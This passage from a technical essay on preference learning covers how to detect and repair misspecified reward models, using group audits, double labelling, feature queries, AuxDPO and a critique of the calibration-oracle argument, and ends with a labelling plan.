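The model looks perfectly calibrated over the whole audit set, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Grouping the pairs by prompt type shows that its predictions are too high for some types and too low for others, by nearly six standard errors in each direction.

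The developer should choose the groups before looking at the labels. With ten groups of 40 pairs, each group's standard error is 7.9 points. Even if the reward model is correct, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will differ from its predictions by two standard errors or more. Keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 5% requires a threshold of about 22 points, so the audit would miss a true error of 20 points more than half the time. Detecting an error of 5 points in one group with 80% probability takes about 785 labels from that group.

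### Noise or misfit?

In this example, the average log loss is 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%. From that figure alone, the developer can't tell whether annotators hardly care about length or the model lacks something. A second label for each pair, from a different annotator, helps to separate the two. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the longer answer wins and 0 otherwise, p the true probability and p̂ the predicted one. Then

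E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)².

The noise in the two labels is independent, so it averages out and leaves the squared misfit, which is 0.04 here. With 200 pairs labelled twice, the standard error is about 0.0175, so the squared misfit is 2.3 standard errors from zero. Grouping gave much stronger evidence from the same 400 labels, but double labelling doesn't require guessing which groups matter. The two annotators have to be different people drawn at random, because one person answering twice would make a consistent personal taste look like misfit.

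Singh and Davidov (2026) prove a related result in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, for models that give each item its own score. If people measure the difference between every two items m times, the average squared gap between the measured and fitted differences approaches

ψ² + σ²/m

as the number of items grows. Here σ² is the noise variance and ψ² is the average squared size of the cyclic part of the preferences, which no scores can reproduce. Repeated measurements reduce only the noise term. The test also needs the compared pairs to form closed loops. If they form a tree, some set of scores fits them perfectly and the test can't find anything. That happened in the earlier cycle of three outputs when we left out one pair. A dataset with one pair per prompt therefore can't reveal cycles among the outputs for a prompt, while labelling all six pairs of four outputs provides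 three independent checks. Singh and Davidov's main results are for numerical differences, such as winning margins in basketball, where they found cycles among teams. Preference labels usually record only the winner.

Another way to separate noise from misfit is to train a larger model. If the small model's audit loss stays flat as training labels accumulate but a larger model's loss is lower, the small model class was too restrictive. Giving the length model a separate weight for each prompt type lowers its loss from 0.688 to 0.605, an improvement of 0.083 with a standard error of 0.020 on the 400 audit labels. If the loss doesn't fall, annotators may be that divided, or the larger model may lack the same feature as the small one. Double labels can help distinguish these cases.

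A developer can also refit the model to labels from a different query distribution and compare the estimates. In the three-output example, 200 labels on pair 1–3 give α = 1.0 with a standard error of 0.16, while 200 labels on pair 1–2 give α = −0.5 with a standard error of 0.08. A correct model would give similar estimates from both. This check needs no new labels if the developer already has labels on both randomly chosen and selected pairs, but agreement doesn't prove that the model is right, since both sets may lack the same kind of pair.

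*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into many simpler features, and reports a recognisable pattern when a reward model relies on unstable features. A learner could use this pattern to choose which pairs to audit, but it would still need labels to tell whether the reward model's predictions for those pairs are wrong.

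### Asking about features and reasons

An audit can show where a reward model fails without showing why. In the South African president example, one follow-up question could establish whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caveat or the length.

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem for longer. Bobu and colleagues had a robot arm estimate how well any of its candidate objectives explained a person's demonstrations or physical corrections, and use that estimate to decide how to learn from them. This protects the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't supply the missing objective. A poor fit can also mean that the person is erratic.

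In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu look for features that a person taught badly. If she paid attention to a feature, such as how far the robot stays from a laptop, its value should vary little between her demonstrations. High variance means either that she doesn't care about the feature or that she neglected it while concentrating on something else. The robot names the doubtful features and asks her about them, then combines her new demonstrations with the old ones.

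*Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper by the same researchers, uses comparisons instead of new demonstrations. The diagnosis sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The method then edits the probability distribution over reward weights that the robot learned from the demonstrations. It keeps the distribution for well-taught features, makes it flat for neglected ones and concentrates it near zero for irrelevant ones. An information-gain rule then favours pairs that differ in the neglected features, where most of the uncertainty now lies. Without this edit, the robot starts out overconfident and has to use its first queries to correct that. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

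The paper simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop, with 20 combinations of neglected features. On average, the edited distribution led to a reward 13.0% higher than ordinary information gain did after five queries, and 11.3% higher after ten. The paper's headline figure of 30.8% comes from one combination after four queries. Telling the simulated person what to focus on helped at first. But when only one feature was neglected, the reward later declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

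In a study with 12 people, the edited distribution and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten queries, and the two together worked best. Explanations also cut participants' reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers told participants which four objectives to pursue and gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study shows that well-chosen questions can recover a known reward, but not whether the diagnosis works on real people's demonstrations. In the simulations, the robot made its own diagnosis, and when it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, the reward fell until later answers made up for the mistake.

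The method also starts from a list of candidate features that includes everything relevant. It corrects a wrong account of how the person taught, but it can't add a feature that the reward class lacks. For example, if a robot carrying a knife didn't have distance to the cat on its list, no comparison could give that distance a weight.

### Enlarging the reward class

If annotators name a feature that the model lacks, the developer can add it. Otherwise, the developer can switch to a more flexible model, such as the Gaussian process that kept improving in the earlier simulation after the linear model had stopped. More flexible models need more labels. When the model is correct and the labels match the target distribution, the trace in Ge and colleagues' formula equals d, the number of free parameters, and chance error adds about d/(2n) to the log loss after n labels.

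The second length weight in the audit example lowers the loss by 0.083, so it is worth adding once there are about six labels. Moving from 100 features to 4,096 would need about 24,000 labels to be worthwhile if it lowered the loss by the same amount, and about 200,000 if it lowered the loss by only 0.01. Penalising large weights can reduce the number of labels needed, but the penalty then limits what the model can express.

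Concept-based reward models add features that people can inspect. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) scores each output on ten concepts, including correctness and verbosity, and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Such a model could represent a preference for long essays but short factual answers. An information-gain rule chooses which pair and which concept to ask about. In tests where GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, this rule helped the model learn the concepts faster than random choices did, which made the model easier to inspect, but its accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same. The model is also limited to its ten concepts, so if annotators like humour, it can reward humour only to the extent that humour correlates with those concepts.

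AuxDPO, the remedy proposed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, enlarges the set of rewards that DPO can fit while leaving the policy class alone. It adds an offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each output y, subject to the condition

Σ π₀(y) δ(y) ∇ ln π₀(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The condition means that the offsets have no effect on the best policy when the penalty is strong enough to keep it near the base policy. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy class could not have used.

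In the three-output example, the condition requires outputs 1 and 2 to have the same offset. AuxDPO can therefore fit rewards of the form (α + δ, −α + δ, 0), measured relative to output 3. It fits the true rewards (1, 2, 0) exactly with δ = 1.5 and α = −0.5, and this solution gives the best policy in the class when β is large. Every allocation of labels that links the three outputs leads to this solution, including the 5%, 90% and 5% split that made ordinary DPO rank the best output last.

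The theorem doesn't guarantee the result for large language models. Gopalan and colleagues use two offsets per label and note that a language model usually has far more parameters than there are offsets. The gradients of different outputs are then likely to be linearly independent, and if they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the theorem's condition exactly. For large models, they therefore enforce the condition only approximately, within each batch, and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero.

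AuxDPO still beat DPO in all 12 comparisons in their tests, which used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, the largest model answered 25% of questions correctly before training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27% correctly with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 47% correctly with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. They also report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last layer or a few added weights, as we would expect if it compensates for a limited policy class. They didn't vary which pairs had labels, so the experiments don't show whether AuxDPO makes active selection safer.

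### Would a perfect flag make the error cheap to fix?

All these repairs are easier if the developer knows which prompts are affected. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that a "calibration oracle", which flags exactly the prompts with biased feedback, is enough to overcome the misspecification.

The theorem considers two possible worlds whose reward functions differ only on a share h of prompts, the hard ones. On hard prompts, a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. On all other prompts the labels are coin flips. Let γ be the reward lost by choosing the policy for the wrong world. After n prompts, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

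(γ/4) e^(−nhκ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε), or about 8ε² for small ε.

With the flag, a majority vote over the labels on hard prompts brings the expected loss down to η after about

ln(γ/η) / (2hε²)

prompts on average.

These results don't show that the flag helps. Solving the first result for n gives the same dependence on h and ε as the second. The lower bound comes from comparing two fully specified worlds, so it also applies to a learner that is told in advance which prompts are hard.

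The flag could still save labels, because the developer doesn't have to pay for labels on unflagged prompts. The next table shows results for the majority vote with h = 5%, ε = 0.1 and a target loss of 1% of γ.

| Flag | Hard prompts among those labelled | Labels | Prompts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 230 | 4,600 |
| Catches 80% of hard prompts, with 10% false alarms | 30% | 2,600 | 19,400 |
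| None | 5% | 92,000 | 92,000 |

False alarms greatly increase the number of prompts the vote needs, because their labels are coin flips that dilute it. Gaikwad's theorem on noisy flags leaves out this dilution. It gives a minimum of about 5,800 prompts for the middle row, less than a third of what the vote needs. Without a flag, a cleverer method than a simple vote might need fewer labels, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

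The theorem has a more basic problem, which is that the labels can be the same in both worlds. The simulation that Gaikwad proposes has two actions, and the better one on each hard prompt switches between the worlds. Suppose action A is better in the first world and annotators choose it 60% of the time. In the second world B is better, but annotators choose it only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. No number of these labels can identify the right world, even with a perfect flag. The vote works if annotators choose the better action more than half the time in both worlds, but then their labels are noisy rather than misleading. When they usually choose the worse action, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as an expert's judgement or a check of the facts.

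Gaikwad suggests building a flag by training a classifier to find large errors in an audit set, or by looking for disagreement between two models, but reports no experiments. Building one could take more labels than it saves. If a hard group contains 5% of prompts and the prediction is off by 10 points there, detecting the error with 80% probability takes about 200 labels if every prompt comes from that group, or 3,900 if prompts are drawn at random. A developer who already suspects certain types of prompt should therefore draw audit pairs from each type directly, and weight the types by their target shares when estimating the overall loss.

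### A procedure for 2,000 labels

The following plan combines these tests and repairs. The allocation is a judgement, and no published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Labels | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group the prompts by type. Draw 400 random pairs for the audit set and get a second annotator's label for 200 of them. | 600 | The statistics are standard. Singh and Davidov tested their own checks mainly on numerical comparisons. |
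| 2. Label 400 more random pairs, train a small and a large reward model on them, and compare their audit losses. | 400 | *WorldPM* compared model sizes, but not to guide selection. |
| 3. If a group shows a large error, ask annotators for their reasons on 50 of its pairs. Add the missing feature or enlarge the class. | 50 | Tested on robots, for neglected features on a known list. |
| 4. If the repaired model passes the audit, use a selection rule, mix in random picks and record every selection probability. | 650 | Tested in parts, with mixed results for selection and little evidence on weighting preference labels. |
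| 5. Audit the final model on 300 new random pairs. | 300 | Untested as part of this sequence. |

The second audit is necessary because the developer used the first to choose the model, so the first makes that model look better than it is. The two audits take 900 labels. In the earlier illustration, with v = 10 and k = 4, losing 900 of 2,000 labels raises the selection rule's chance error by about 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 sampling bias that the audits might detect. If there is no bias, the developer has accepted that extra error only for reassurance. The audits don't need to grow with the total number of labels, so they would take less than 5% of 20,000 labels.

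If the model still fails after step 3 and the developer can't find a better model class, the developer should collect the remaining labels on randomly selected pairs, which at least avoид sampling bias.
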